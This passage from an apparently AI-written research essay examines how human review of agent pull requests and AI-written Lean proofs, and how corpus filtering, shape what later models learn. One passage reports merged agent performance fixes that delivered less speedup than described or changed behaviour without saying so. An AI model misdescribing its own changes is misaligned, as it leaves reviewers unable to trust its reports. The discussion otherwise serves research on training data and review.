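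Reviewers may also miss some faults consistently. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how closely new functions resembled functions that a project already had. Agents' code was about 1.87 times as redundant as people's, yet reviewers' comments on agents' work were no more negative. But the redundancy figure comes only from crewAI, while the comments came from a wider set of Python projects. Outsiders approved just 31 of 283 agent pull requests in crewAI, so much of the redundant code was probably never merged.

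Even a careful reviewer may not test whether a change works as described. Qi and colleagues rebuilt and timed 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three improved speed by less than described, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved in ways that were not described. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, so their results may overstate how often such fixes fail. A later model that trains on these repositories gets all 30 as examples of accepted work.

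### Why projects turn code down

Most rejections don't show what people dislike. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejections and found that the agent had visibly failed in 35.7% of them, for example because tests broke. Another 31.2% resulted from how the project worked, such as a duplicate request or a long silence, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of 306 rejected bug fixes. The study found no clear reason for 49.3%. Another 17.3% closed automatically after a period of inactivity. The agent broke down in 7.5% of cases, automatic checks failed in 6.9%, another change replaced the fix in 5.9%, and the fix was wrong or incomplete in 5.6%. Only 2.6% were rejected because developers preferred a different approach.

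Reviewers argue more about performance fixes. Qi and colleagues examined 480 rejections and found that a reviewer disliked the design in 6% and doubted the benefit in another 6%. In one case, Copilot added a service to the GitButler project that stored users' names and email addresses to avoid looking them up repeatedly. A maintainer closed the request within 90 minutes because the project's query system could already do this. This was a clear judgement about design, but someone reading the final code would see no sign of it.

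If the many unexplained rejections had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, disagreement over approach or design would account for about 5% of the rejected bug fixes and 15% of the rejected performance fixes. The real figures could be higher, because a maintainer who dislikes a design may not bother to explain why to a bot. Still, the absence of a particular kind of code from a repository is poor evidence that people didn't want it. Some rejections involved no human decision, since Devin closes its own requests after seven days without activity.

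### Survival as a slower selection

People keep editing a repository after a merge, and a corpus builder who copies it a year later gets only the code that remains. In principle, this second round of selection could correct hasty merges.

Rahman and colleagues tested how long merged code lasts in 215 repositories. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, at least five months for every line. Later commits changed or deleted 34.5% of human-written lines, 38.0% of Devin's and 24.1% of those written by the other four agents, with each pull request weighted equally.

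They summarized the comparison as a *hazard ratio*, which here means how likely an agent's line is to change at any given moment relative to a human line in the same repository. It was 0.83 for all agents together, so agents' code lasted somewhat longer. But when each line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because a few very large pull requests dominated the result. The researchers give an example with 100 pull requests, where one adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. That means 91% of the lines changed, but only 1% of the pull requests did.

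Other researchers had disagreed about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or less long. In November 2026 the same team, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, published a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which varied nine choices of method across 88 analyses of their data. For code from the four agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But lines in one repository often change together, and after allowing for this only 3 analyses showed that result, no more than random labels would produce. The evidence suggests that supervised agents' code lasts at least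 as long as human code, but nobody has shown a reliable difference for Devin's.

Survival is also weak evidence that anyone likes the code. In the first study, 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code fixed bugs, and 38.3% improved the software or added features, which doesn't necessarily mean the old code was bad. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether its agent-written code would change than the code itself was, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Code in files that people rarely edit tends to survive, whatever they think of it.

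Later fixes come closer to a judgement on the original pull request. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that corrected a fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had received such a fix. In a comparison over the same period and in the same repositories, the odds of receiving one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests. The agent that opened the original also opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%, though a person may well have noticed the fault and asked the agent to fix it.

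This seems to conflict with the November 2026 follow-up, in which people made most of the later changes to agents' code, because that study counted every kind of change over months, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed repairs in the first 30 days. Repairs are also too rare to correct much. If 4.5% of merges get one in the first month, the other 95.5% stay in the repository without one for at least that long.

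### Rules that change the gate

Some projects have responded by changing what a merge requires. In August 2026, five teams behind the programming language Rust adopted an LLM policy for its main repository. Nelson (2026), who originally wrote the rules, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that a polished, well-tested pull request is no longer evidence that somebody put in effort and understood the change. Nelson adds that most of the work of reviewing is deciding whether a change is a good idea, rather than catching bugs.

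The policy allows code originally written by a language model only in non-critical parts of the project, and only if the contributor discloses it, arranges the change in advance and includes tests. Reviewers handle such code only if they volunteer, and an AI review cannot replace a human one. Where people follow these rules, a merge of AI code in Rust reflects considerably more human judgement than a four-minute self-merge. The rules also keep most AI-written code out of critical parts of the compiler, so later models will learn little from it about what reviewers would accept there.

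The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a project whose code is used in many compilers, requires contributors to read and review everything an AI tool wrote before asking others to look at it. Contributors remain fully accountable for that work. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. Contributors should label work that contains substantial AI output, for example with an "Assisted-by:" line in the commit message.

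LLVM introduced labels to help reviewers, and explicitly not to track which parts of the code are AI-written. The label is attached to the change, so a copy of the finished files does not include it. It also depends on contributors being honest. Nelson concedes that parts of Rust's policy are unenforceable and tells reviewers not to treat style as proof that someone used AI. AIDev finds Claude Code's work through labels of this kind, so where contributors omit them, researchers will count AI code as human or miss it. AIDev's records end before Rust adopted its policy, so they can't show whether the new rules work.

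### How often a merge is a considered choice

In popular projects in 2025, Peralta and colleagues found visible evidence that a reviewer changed the result in 15.4% of merges. A looser test is formal approval by someone other than the submitter, which 28% of merged performance fixes had. So a second person visibly made a considered choice in roughly one merge in six to one in four. The share is far higher in projects like the five that Qi and colleagues compared, and it has probably risen since. It is probably lower in the small repositories that supply most of AIDev, where the person who asked for the code is often the only one who could review it.

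The share of merged AI code that involved human judgement must be higher than the visible share, because people also read code without commenting and discard drafts in private. But the choices researchers can see seem to depend more on the code's source than on how it is written. Projects mostly decide whether to trust an agent, and the person who starts the agent decides which job is worth doing. Merged AI code is therefore better evidence of which tasks people give to agents than of which of several working solutions they prefer.

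## What human reviewers add to proofs a computer has already checked

Reviewers of ordinary code are partly checking that it works, so the decision to merge it reflects both correctness and taste. Mathlib largely separates the two, because Lean has checked every proof before a maintainer approves it. Reviewers who then change or reject a proof do so for other reasons. If human preferences reach later models through adopted outputs, a formal library like Mathlib should be one of the easiest places to find them.

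Reviewers still have to check meaning, because Lean can't tell whether a definition or statement is the one that mathematicians intended.

### How Mathlib reviews a pull request

Once a pull request passes the automatic tests, it can join a public queue. Mathlib tells contributors to expect a review within a few weeks. Reviewers usually leave comments and hand the request back, and it returns to the queue once the contributor has addressed the comments. Members of a reviewer team can recommend it to the maintainers, and after a maintainer approves it, software tests the change again and merges it. Sometimes a maintainer lets the contributor make the last small edits and start the merge alone, so nobody else may have read the final version.

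Reviewers' time is scarce. In slides for a seminar talk, Rothgang counted only 53 Mathlib reviewers, including the maintainers. In a roadmap cited by Xie and colleagues, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library's development, put the backlog at roughly 300 pull requests, with a median wait of about two weeks, and named the review queue as the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

Maintainers also decide which mathematics belongs in Mathlib. They almost always welcome a single lemma in an existing theory, but may turn down a new theory if mathematics departments don't usually teach or study it. They may also turn down a theory that doesn't interest any of them, because they would have to maintain the code for years. The choice of topics therefore reflects the interests of a few dozen people.

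The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists its questions for reviewers roughly from easiest to hardest, starting with style. A newcomer might call a lemma `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1`, while its name in the library is `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`, because Mathlib writes `mul` for "times" and leaves out what a reader can guess. Documentation comes next, then location. Adding one theorem to a basic file may require that file to load an advanced one, and if no reviewer notices, every project that uses the basic file loads both. This has happened, and a later pull request had to undo it.

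Next, reviewers look for ways to improve the proof. One contributor proved in ten lines that a function reaches every element of its target. A reviewer asked whether there was "really no good way" to use an existing lemma called `Algebra.adjoin_le`, and using it shortened the proof to three lines.

The hardest questions for reviewers concern how a result fits with the rest of the library, such as whether it is general enough for future needs or matches Mathlib's "collective vision". The Lean community admits that this last question is vague, and that reviewers generally need several months of experience to answer such questions. Software already catches many simpler problems, such as formatting errors and missing descriptions. Reviewers' judgement matters most on the hardest questions, which have the least written guidance.

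### A rebuilt proof that became one line

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a small example, Mathlib pull request 11640. A closed map is a function between two spaces that sends closed sets to closed sets. If you keep only the points that such a function sends into a chosen set $s$, the restricted function is still closed. Mathlib already had this result, but the first version of the pull request proved it from scratch. In the version that maintainers merged, the proof is one line, `H.restrictPreimage s`, where `H` is the assumption that the original function is closed.

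Lean accepts both proofs, but the reviewed one is easier to read, and if someone later changes the definition of a closed map, there is only one argument to repair. Mathlib's files contain only the reviewed, one-line proof, so a model trained on them gets an example of looking for an existing result before proving a new one.

Some of this work didn't need a person. Lean's `exact?` command searches the library for a result that proves the current goal, and it would probably have found this one. Human review adds what the available automatic checks miss, so it adds less as those checks improve.

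Caldwell does not say who wrote the first version, so the case is evidence about review in general. The trial by Liu and colleagues is better evidence on AI-written proofs, because maintainers there merged three of six AI-written lemmas. One was the lemma about the Grönwall bound. Another states that two random variables that are equal with probability 1 have the same central moments, including variance. The third is a similarly small fact about restricting probability distributions to part of a space.

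Liu and colleagues had picked the six from their 1,506 proofs, so the result doesn't show how the rest would have done. They spent about 46 cents on AI services per finished proof, not counting their own tidying or the maintainers' time.

Mathlib's own contributor guide was harsher, stating that, as of March 2026, AI-written code failed to meet the library's standards "by a large margin". Models have improved much since then, so this may be out of date. In Rothgang's thread about disclosing AI use, Violeta Hernández gave a reason for caution that may hold for longer. She said that AI tools make decisions the contributor may not be aware of. Unless a reviewer questions those decisions, the model's habits enter the library without anyone having chosen them.

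### Whether a model can recognize the accepted version

If reviewers' judgement leaves visible traces in the text, a capable reader should be able to tell accepted code from code that reviewers sent back. Xie and colleagues built the MathlibPR dataset to test this. In the dataset, the "accepted" version of a pull request is the one merged into Mathlib. The others are the first version that passed the build, if it was revised before the merge, and the last version of a request that was closed without merging. All 15,895 versions build, so a model can't do well just by spotting errors that Lean would catch.

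Of the 4,486 versions that were not accepted, 3,687 are early drafts of work that maintainers later merged, and the other 799 come from requests that never succeeded. So in nearly a third of the 11,409 accepted contributions, someone changed the code after it had already passed the computer's check. Contributors will have made some of those changes on their own initiative, and the dataset covers only part of Mathlib's history. Even so, human judgement seems to shape Mathlib more through revision than through rejection, and the theorems about selection don't cover revision.

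The models received the code, the surrounding files, summaries of Mathlib's guidance on naming, style and documentation, the results of automatic checks, and the contributor's description, but not the reviewers' comments. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, could also search a copy of the library. Because agents are expensive to run, they judged 500 accepted versions and 500 others, while the smaller models judged the whole dataset.

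| System | Accepted versions it called ready | Other versions it called not ready | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 12.0% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Codex did well on accepted versions because it called nearly every version ready. Judging by the totals, it also approved about 83% of the versions that were not accepted, so its approval gave a maintainer very little information. In a separate test on pairs of versions from the same pull request, DeepSeek and Qwen preferred the accepted one about half the time, which is about what chance would produce.

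The dataset's labels are partly to blame. Xie and colleagues read the history of 30 pull requests that never merged and found a documented technical objection in 20. A model could have found the objection in the material it received in only 15 of those 20. Other requests may have closed because the contributor lost interest. But leaving out all the never-merged requests changed the scores by less than a percentage point, so the larger problem is probably the drafts, some of which may differ only slightly from the final version. The summaries in the prompt also covered mostly the easier items on the reviewers' checklist. No Mathlib expert has taken the same test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

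GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, and both agents' models are old by now. Caldwell tested newer models, but in a different way. Each of the 218 test cases pairs a definition or theorem as it was before review with the version Mathlib accepted. An AI judge scores each version without knowing about the other, on its use of the library, use of automation, structure, statement and conventions. The judge can consult the library as it stood at the time. It is right about a pair if the accepted version gets the higher score.

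Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 80.8% of the pairs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 75.2%. Two models with downloadable weights reached about 70% at a tenth of Sonnet's cost. Even the weakest of the six judges reached 63.5%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. For pull request 11640, every judge rated the rebuilt proof lower every time, and one quoted the existing result it had found in the library.

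Newer models are probably better at this, but the two tests are too different to show by how much. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from the same generation as the one Codex used, got 68.7% on Caldwell's pairs, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the change of test. Claude Sonnet 5 had picked the pairs, keeping those with significant differences, and then scored highest as a judge. The accepted versions are also in a public library that these models have probably trained on, so a judge might prefer them partly because they are familiar. Running the same judge again reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts.

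This is still encouraging for the preference view. When reviewers substantially change a proof, the new version usually looks better to a reader who doesn't know about the review. A later model trained on the accepted text can therefore learn from it, at least about qualities such as reusing existing results.

### What libraries look like without line-by-line review

By late 2026, AI systems had written several large Lean libraries with little human review. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four of them with Mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution: CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics.

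They counted features that affect how easily others can build on a library. An *inline claim* is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use it. An *instance* is a declaration that something belongs to a general type. For example, an instance declaring that the integers form a ring lets Lean apply every result about rings to them automatically. A *private* declaration is one that other files cannot use.

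| Library | Line-by-line human review | Inline claims per theorem | Instances | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Yes | 0.21 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | Yes | 0.31 | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | Yes | 0.64 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs | Yes | 0.89 | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| FormalFrontier | Little or none | 0.81 | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | Little or none | 0.89 | 3.2% | 14.0% |
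| CSLib Frontier | Little or none | 1.61 | 0.8% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | Little or none | 3.22 | 1.2% | 37.1% |

The median proof was also longer in the AI-generated libraries, at 22 to 49 tokens (the small units that make up Lean code), compared with 10 to 17 in the three reviewed libraries. In Atlas, 61% of the text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. The most informative comparison is between CSLib and CSLib Frontier because they cover the same subject, though they also differ in size and aim.

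People review Mathlib's archive, but it has as many inline claims per theorem as Tau Ceti. Its contributors write proofs to reach one particular theorem, as many AI systems do, and Asher and Pellegrino concluded that this purpose may explain part of the difference in how proofs are built. It doesn't explain the differences in instances and private declarations, where the archive resembles the other reviewed code.

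There are other possible causes. Mathlib is older, and its contributors have reworked it many times. The subject also matters, since the number of inline claims varies by a factor of 17 between areas of Mathlib. No one has shown that these counts correspond to what maintainers mean by quality.

The census also can't separate the writer's effect from the reviewer's. Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. By that rule, the AI-written Grönwall lemma counts as human-written. Researchers could test the effect of review more fairly by putting half of a batch of AI-written proofs through Mathlib-style review and comparing the two halves. The census does show which habits a later model would learn from code that nobody reviews closely: proving facts on the spot, hiding declarations from other files and rarely connecting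 new objects to general theory.

### The part of a preference that nobody has written down

If reviewers' standards could all be written as rules, developers could train models on those rules and would have little need for the examples that reviewers accepted. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the rules leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements, such as decisions to accept papers, merge code or upvote jokes. They then set 42 tasks in which a model had to predict people's choices, including which of about 8,500 Mathlib pull requests maintainers merged.

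They treat people's preference for a text $x$ as a sum:

$$P(x) = V(x) + A(x) + T(x) + \varepsilon(x).$$

$V$ is the part a program can check, such as whether tests pass. $A$ is the part a written criterion can describe to an AI judge, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument". $T$ is the rest of the preference that people share, and $\varepsilon$ is noise and personal taste.

To estimate the parts, the researchers used several methods to search for criteria that predict people's choices, and wrote each criterion both as a program and as an instruction to a judge. They then trained one model on the programs' results, one on the results of both the programs and the judge, and a "full" model on the text as well as the criteria. The *articulability gap* is the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model trained on all the criteria without the text.

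They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen other one, so that guessing scores 0.5. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The written criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of the preference that the full model could predict, which leaves a gap of 43%.

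The gap was 8–26% across the mathematics tasks and 8–28% across the software tasks. If Mathlib merges fall within the range for mathematics, written criteria and programs can account for roughly three quarters or more of what is predictable about them. Most of the remaining, smaller part of a reviewer's judgement would then be hard to put into words.

Programs alone did much worse on informal mathematics. On Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, programs that checked formulas and proofs scored at most 0.55 in predicting which answer the questioner would accept, while described criteria scored 0.65 to 0.66. Correctness matters to the person asking, but the programs could hardly use it to choose between answers.

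A gap like this could mean that the researchers missed some criteria. They estimated the value of the missing ones with a method that ecologists use to count animals they haven't caught, based on how often new searches turn up something already seen. By that estimate, the missing criteria were worth little, and neither better instructions nor stronger judges closed the gap. The researchers also tried to remove misleading clues, such as a text's length or when it was posted. Some may remain, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that everything in the gap is tacit knowledge.

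They also found that the more a preference model emphasized written criteria, the more of the unwritten part it lost, but the reverse did not happen. If developers used ProofJudge's scores as a reward for training models to write better proofs, as Caldwell suggests, the models might become very good at the five listed qualities but worse at unlisted ones.

Adopted outputs could help here, because an accepted proof has the unwritten qualities as well as the written ones. This is probably the best argument formal mathematics offers for the preference view. But the full models in this research learned from labeled examples of both chosen and unchosen texts. A later model gets only the accepted proofs, mixed with the rest of its corpus, and will presumably recover less.

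### The dispute over unreviewed libraries

In *sloplib*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Kevin Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, asked what would go wrong if AI systems took over a copy of Mathlib and filled it with correct but ugly proofs (Buzzard, 2026). AI was already solving some research problems in Lean, but not in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory, because Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state those problems. Buzzard guessed that about 1,000 definitions were missing across mathematics and that AI might supply them in months instead of years. He argued that if people only want to know what is true, it may not matter what the proofs look like.

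Buzzard was not planning to build such a library and expected to lose the argument. Joseph Myers pointed out that if each layer of a theory is ten times longer than it should be, a theory with $n$ layers could be $10^n$ times longer. Michael Rothgang replied that finding the right definitions is the hardest part in differential geometry. Buzzard then asked a cheap version of Claude to define a connected reductive group, a basic object in the Langlands program, and its definition left out the condition that makes the group reductive. Buzzard recalled that people had needed three attempts to get some of Mathlib's definitions right. This discussion took place in February 2026, and newer models may do better.

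Jireh Loreaux objected to an unreviewed library because people formalize mathematics to explain it, teach it and find better abstractions, as well as to check that theorems are true. This objection doesn't depend on how good the models are. Others thought checking alone would be very useful. Marcin Pilipczuk hoped that computer science conferences would one day require a Lean proof with each paper, because reviewers are too overloaded to read a hurried 50-page appendix.

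Shreyas Srinivas warned that an unreviewed library would probably grow much faster than Mathlib and would become training data for the next generation of models. Srinivas had heard from a user of Isabelle, another proof language, that models sometimes wrote Lean code in the middle of Isabelle files, and took this as a sign that the quantity of training data matters as well as its quality. Michal Buran replied that good curation of the training data would suppress this effect.

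Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already drafted a plan for such a library, called *merely-true*. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, quotes their rules in full. Any contribution from an approved account would merge automatically, with no human review, if it compiled without gaps or new assumptions. When Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the project would delete every file that no longer compiled and leave the AI systems to restore them. Morrison and Commelin hoped that the library would be useful "as shared training data", the use that worried Srinivas. Morrison wrote in the thread that they had never launched it.

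Floris van Doorn doubted that a large unreviewed library was a good idea, but he liked small experiments and called the deletion rule the plan's "most genius" one. It would filter proofs without reviewers, since only those sturdy enough to survive an update would stay. Maintainers also want sturdy proofs, so a later model would learn one quality people care about even though no one had judged the files.

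thequantummilkman proposed going further and merging only changes that improve a score. The score would add up the logarithms of the library's total length, its number of style violations, the sum of the squared lengths of its proofs, and its compile time, with lower being better. Squaring penalizes long proofs, so splitting one proof of 40 tokens into two of 20 halves its contribution to that sum. This would push AI systems away from the long proofs that the census found. But as written, a library with no style violations would get an infinitely good score, and the blogger expects the best library by any such formula to be strange in ways nobody predicted. Different users also want different things from a proof, and a formula has to pick one set of weights.

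Since then, large AI-generated libraries have appeared, but the argument remains unsettled. The four in the census total about 10.9 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.4 million. If a corpus contained one copy of each of these libraries and one of Mathlib, about 13% of its declarations would be private, compared with 1.1% in Mathlib alone, and the share of instances would fall from 10.7% to 4.9%. Mathlib's conventions would then be in the minority in the training data. Buran's remedy would work if developers gave Mathlib more weight or left the other libraries out. That is easy for a whole repository with a known name, but harder once people copy its proofs into their own projects.

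## Which published outputs end up in training sets

Giving Mathlib more weight than a larger, unreviewed library is a decision for corpus builders, who make a second selection after people have adopted the outputs. In the earlier formula, people accept an output $x$ with probability $a(x)$, so accepted outputs have probabilities proportional to $p(x)\,a(x)$. Let $c(x)$ be the average number of times that an accepted output appears in the training data. It is 0 if the builder filters the output out, 1 if the builder includes it once, and higher if the builder repeats it. The later model then trains on outputs in proportion to

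$$p(x)\,a(x)\,c(x).$$

Dataset builders discard most of the public code they collect, because it is full of duplicates, generated files and broken programs. This filtering changes the selection people made when they chose which outputs to publish. Leading AI companies publish little about how they filter, so the clearest examples come from open research.

### How much public code is AI-written

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by December 2024, AI had written 30.1% of the Python functions on GitHub from contributors in the United States, 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The estimates come from a classifier trained to recognize AI-written functions and run on 31 million functions from GitHub. To make AI-written examples for training, the researchers started with human-written functions, mostly from 2018. One language model described each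 function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description.

Classifiers like this can be badly wrong. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), detectors marked 82% of one project's code from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as probably AI-written, but only 70% of its 2025 code. Daniotti's group correctly found about zero AI-written code in 2020, which makes the 30% estimate more believable.

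More recent counts mostly rely on what tools and contributors declare. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) looked for marks that agents left on public pull requests. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched the histories of 5,682 repositories behind heavily used software packages. GitHub's count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), covers pull requests that began with an agent's draft.

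| Share | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1% | Python functions from US contributors that a classifier attributed to AI | December 2024 | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Over 40% | GitHub pull requests that an agent drafted first | September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| 17.8% | 1,990 recent public pull requests with an agent's mark | November 2026 | Amplifying |
| 5.3% | Commits that declare AI help, in heavily used packages | July 2026 | *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* |

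GitHub's figure was 17% as recently as March. GitHub also hosts private code, which outside corpus builders can't collect, and the figure includes proposals that nobody merged. The last two rows are minimums because much AI code isn't labeled. An AI share of about a fifth to two fifths seems reasonable for new public pull requests in late 2026. The share in a whole corpus will be lower because the corpus also contains many years of older code that people wrote.

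The choice of repositories affects the measured share of AI-assisted commits more than the method of detection does. In the first half of 2026, 4.1% of commits in the heavily used packages declared AI help, compared with 1.1% in a sample of 15 large projects. Looking for extra kinds of declaration changed either figure by only about half a percentage point. Someone building a training set can therefore change the amount of AI code in it severalfold, without intending to, by changing the list of repositories.

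### From 16 million pull requests to two million

*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Clean-PR, a training set built from 16.4 million GitHub pull requests. Of these, 38.1% changed no core source file, 25.1% appeared to come from bots, and 24.5% were neither merged nor approved. Some had missing code or changes that could not be reproduced. The categories overlap, and 18.6% had none of these problems.

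The researchers then removed changes to more than five core files and examples that were too long, and kept at most 2,000 pull requests from each repository. This left 2,015,708 examples in 12 programming languages. Lean isn't one of them, so the dataset could not have included the pull request for the Grönwall lemma.

These examples include much more context than the finished files alone would. Each has the pull request's title and description, the original code, the change, and an average of about two comments. Where the description refers to an issue, a separate page for reporting a bug or requesting a feature, the researchers added the issue's text. The later model therefore trains on what somebody asked for as well as the code that a project accepted.

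They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on this material and tested it on SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes resolve real GitHub issues. The table shows the percentage of issues each model resolved on two versions of the test. All three models had the same final fine-tuning.

| Pull requests used before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
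| None | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| 17.4 billion tokens, prepared by an older method | 15.7 | 20.4 |
| 17.7 billion tokens of Clean-PR | 24.3 | 30.6 |

The researchers emphasize gains of 13.6 points on Lite and 12.3 on Verified over Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model. In another experiment using only Python data, leaving out the linked issues, which show what people had asked for, lowered the Verified score from 27.8% to 25.7%.

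The results are weaker evidence of the value of merge decisions, because the older method also kept only merged or approved pull requests. The two datasets differ instead in format, file types and context. If the merge filter were the only filter and kept 75.5% of pull requests, it could make any kind of change at most about 1.32 times as common. Most of the cleaning did not depend on people's preferences among working solutions.

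### People's choices and a model's judgement

Filters that look for code people have merged, starred or maintained rely on those people's choices, while filters that use an AI model's quality score rely on the model's judgement. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on ByteDance's family of 8-billion-parameter code models, describes a pipeline that uses both kinds.

ByteDance collected 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories for its data on code changes. Each repository had at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies that other users make to work on), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. These numbers measure interest in a project rather than in any particular commit, so code written by an agent can pass the filter because of stars the project earned years earlier.

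Star thresholds exclude most repositories that contain AI code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found 587,118 candidate repositories with signs of AI-written commits, of which only 12,770, about 2%, had at least 100 stars. Visible review is probably more common in those repositories than in the rest, so the threshold may favour AI code whose adoption involved more human judgement, though a star is not evidence that anyone reviewed the code.

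ByteDance removed duplicates and files with syntax errors from its collection of individual code files, which cut the raw data by about 98%. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, another company's language model, then scored a sample of 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. A smaller model trained on those scores rated the remaining files, and ByteDance dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth.

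The company did this to minimize human involvement. Its researchers argue that handwritten rules conflict with each other and that people miss errors in tidy code. Their example is a well-commented function that prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible.

The model was biased when it scored web pages about code. It gave high scores to documentation and online shops because of their regular formatting, and low scores to forums, even useful ones. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting the thresholds for each type of site. Programmers use forums to argue about which solution is better and why, so filtering with the original thresholds would have removed some of the most direct evidence of what people want.

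Dropping a tenth of the files is mild selection, because it can make any kind of file at most 1.11 times as common, by the same calculation as for merges. Such a filter is also unlikely to separate human code from AI code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code labelled as AI-written with older code of similar size from the same repositories, and found small differences across more than 50 measures.

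ByteDance selected data more strictly for the final part of pretraining. It started with sets of about 100,000 good examples, chosen partly by quality score, and trained classifiers to find similar material, which yielded about 130 billion tokens. Stricter selection makes the data depend more on what the scoring model rates highly, and makes the process more like the earlier experiments in which models reviewed their own code.

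Removing duplicates also discards information about human choices. If a thousand projects copy the same function, that is some evidence that programmers find it useful, but after deduplication the function appears once, like a function that nobody copied.

### Missing rejections and uneven bot filters

Clean-PR excluded about four million pull requests that projects had not merged, much as JourneyDB left out images that nobody enlarged. This filtering is reasonable, because pretraining on rejected code as if it were ordinary code would teach a model to write more of it. But a later model trained only on accepted changes has no rejected attempts at the same tasks to compare them with.

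Most of those four million rejections would not have taught the model much about taste. But if 5% to 15% of them came from disagreement over approach or design, as in the earlier samples of agents' rejected fixes, the discarded material would still include roughly 200,000 to 600,000 such judgements. Clean-PR also trains on only one final change per pull request, so the model doesn't see the drafts that reviewers sent back, which seem to contain more of the reviewers' judgement than outright rejections do.

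Commit data can preserve both an output and the correction that replaced it. Each of Seed-Coder's commit examples contains the code from before a commit and the change made to it. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, found 12,996 commits that were the first to change a block of code with a comment crediting AI. Most often these commits tidied or extended the code, though many fixed bugs. Only some of the changes are evidence that anyone disliked the original.

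Dataset builders remove contributions from bots mainly to get rid of routine updates, such as a weekly change to a version number. The same rule can remove the work of AI agents that submit from their own accounts, such as Copilot and Devin, while keeping the work of those that submit from a person's account, such as Codex.

The filter would work against a builder who wants human judgement, because reviewers visibly shaped a far larger share of Copilot's merged work than of Codex's. It would remove the labelled code that a second person had examined and keep code that its submitter had merged.

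Clean-PR's rule is less predictable. It filters out usernames that begin or end with "bot" or contain certain words, including "auto". Read literally, it would exclude a person with "auto" in their username but miss Copilot's agent, whose login is `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`, because the name ends in a bracket. How much agent work ended up in the dataset depends on details like this and on when the researchers collected the data.

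Filtering commits by account would miss even more. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits connected with Claude Code by October 2025. Only 28,154 of them (3.3%) used Claude's own account. Most of the others credited Claude in the commit message, which a dataset builder could also search. Codex was harder to find because projects usually squash its pull requests, which erases the attribution. It had opened over 800,000 pull requests in AIDev by mid-2025 but left only 843 recognizable commits.

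A corpus of finished files includes AI labels written inside the code, but not those in commit messages. After excluding false matches, such as a comment that named a human programmer called Claude, Al Mujahid and colleagues collected 35,361 comments in Python and JavaScript files that credited an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". A later model trained on those files can learn from the comments that AI was involved.

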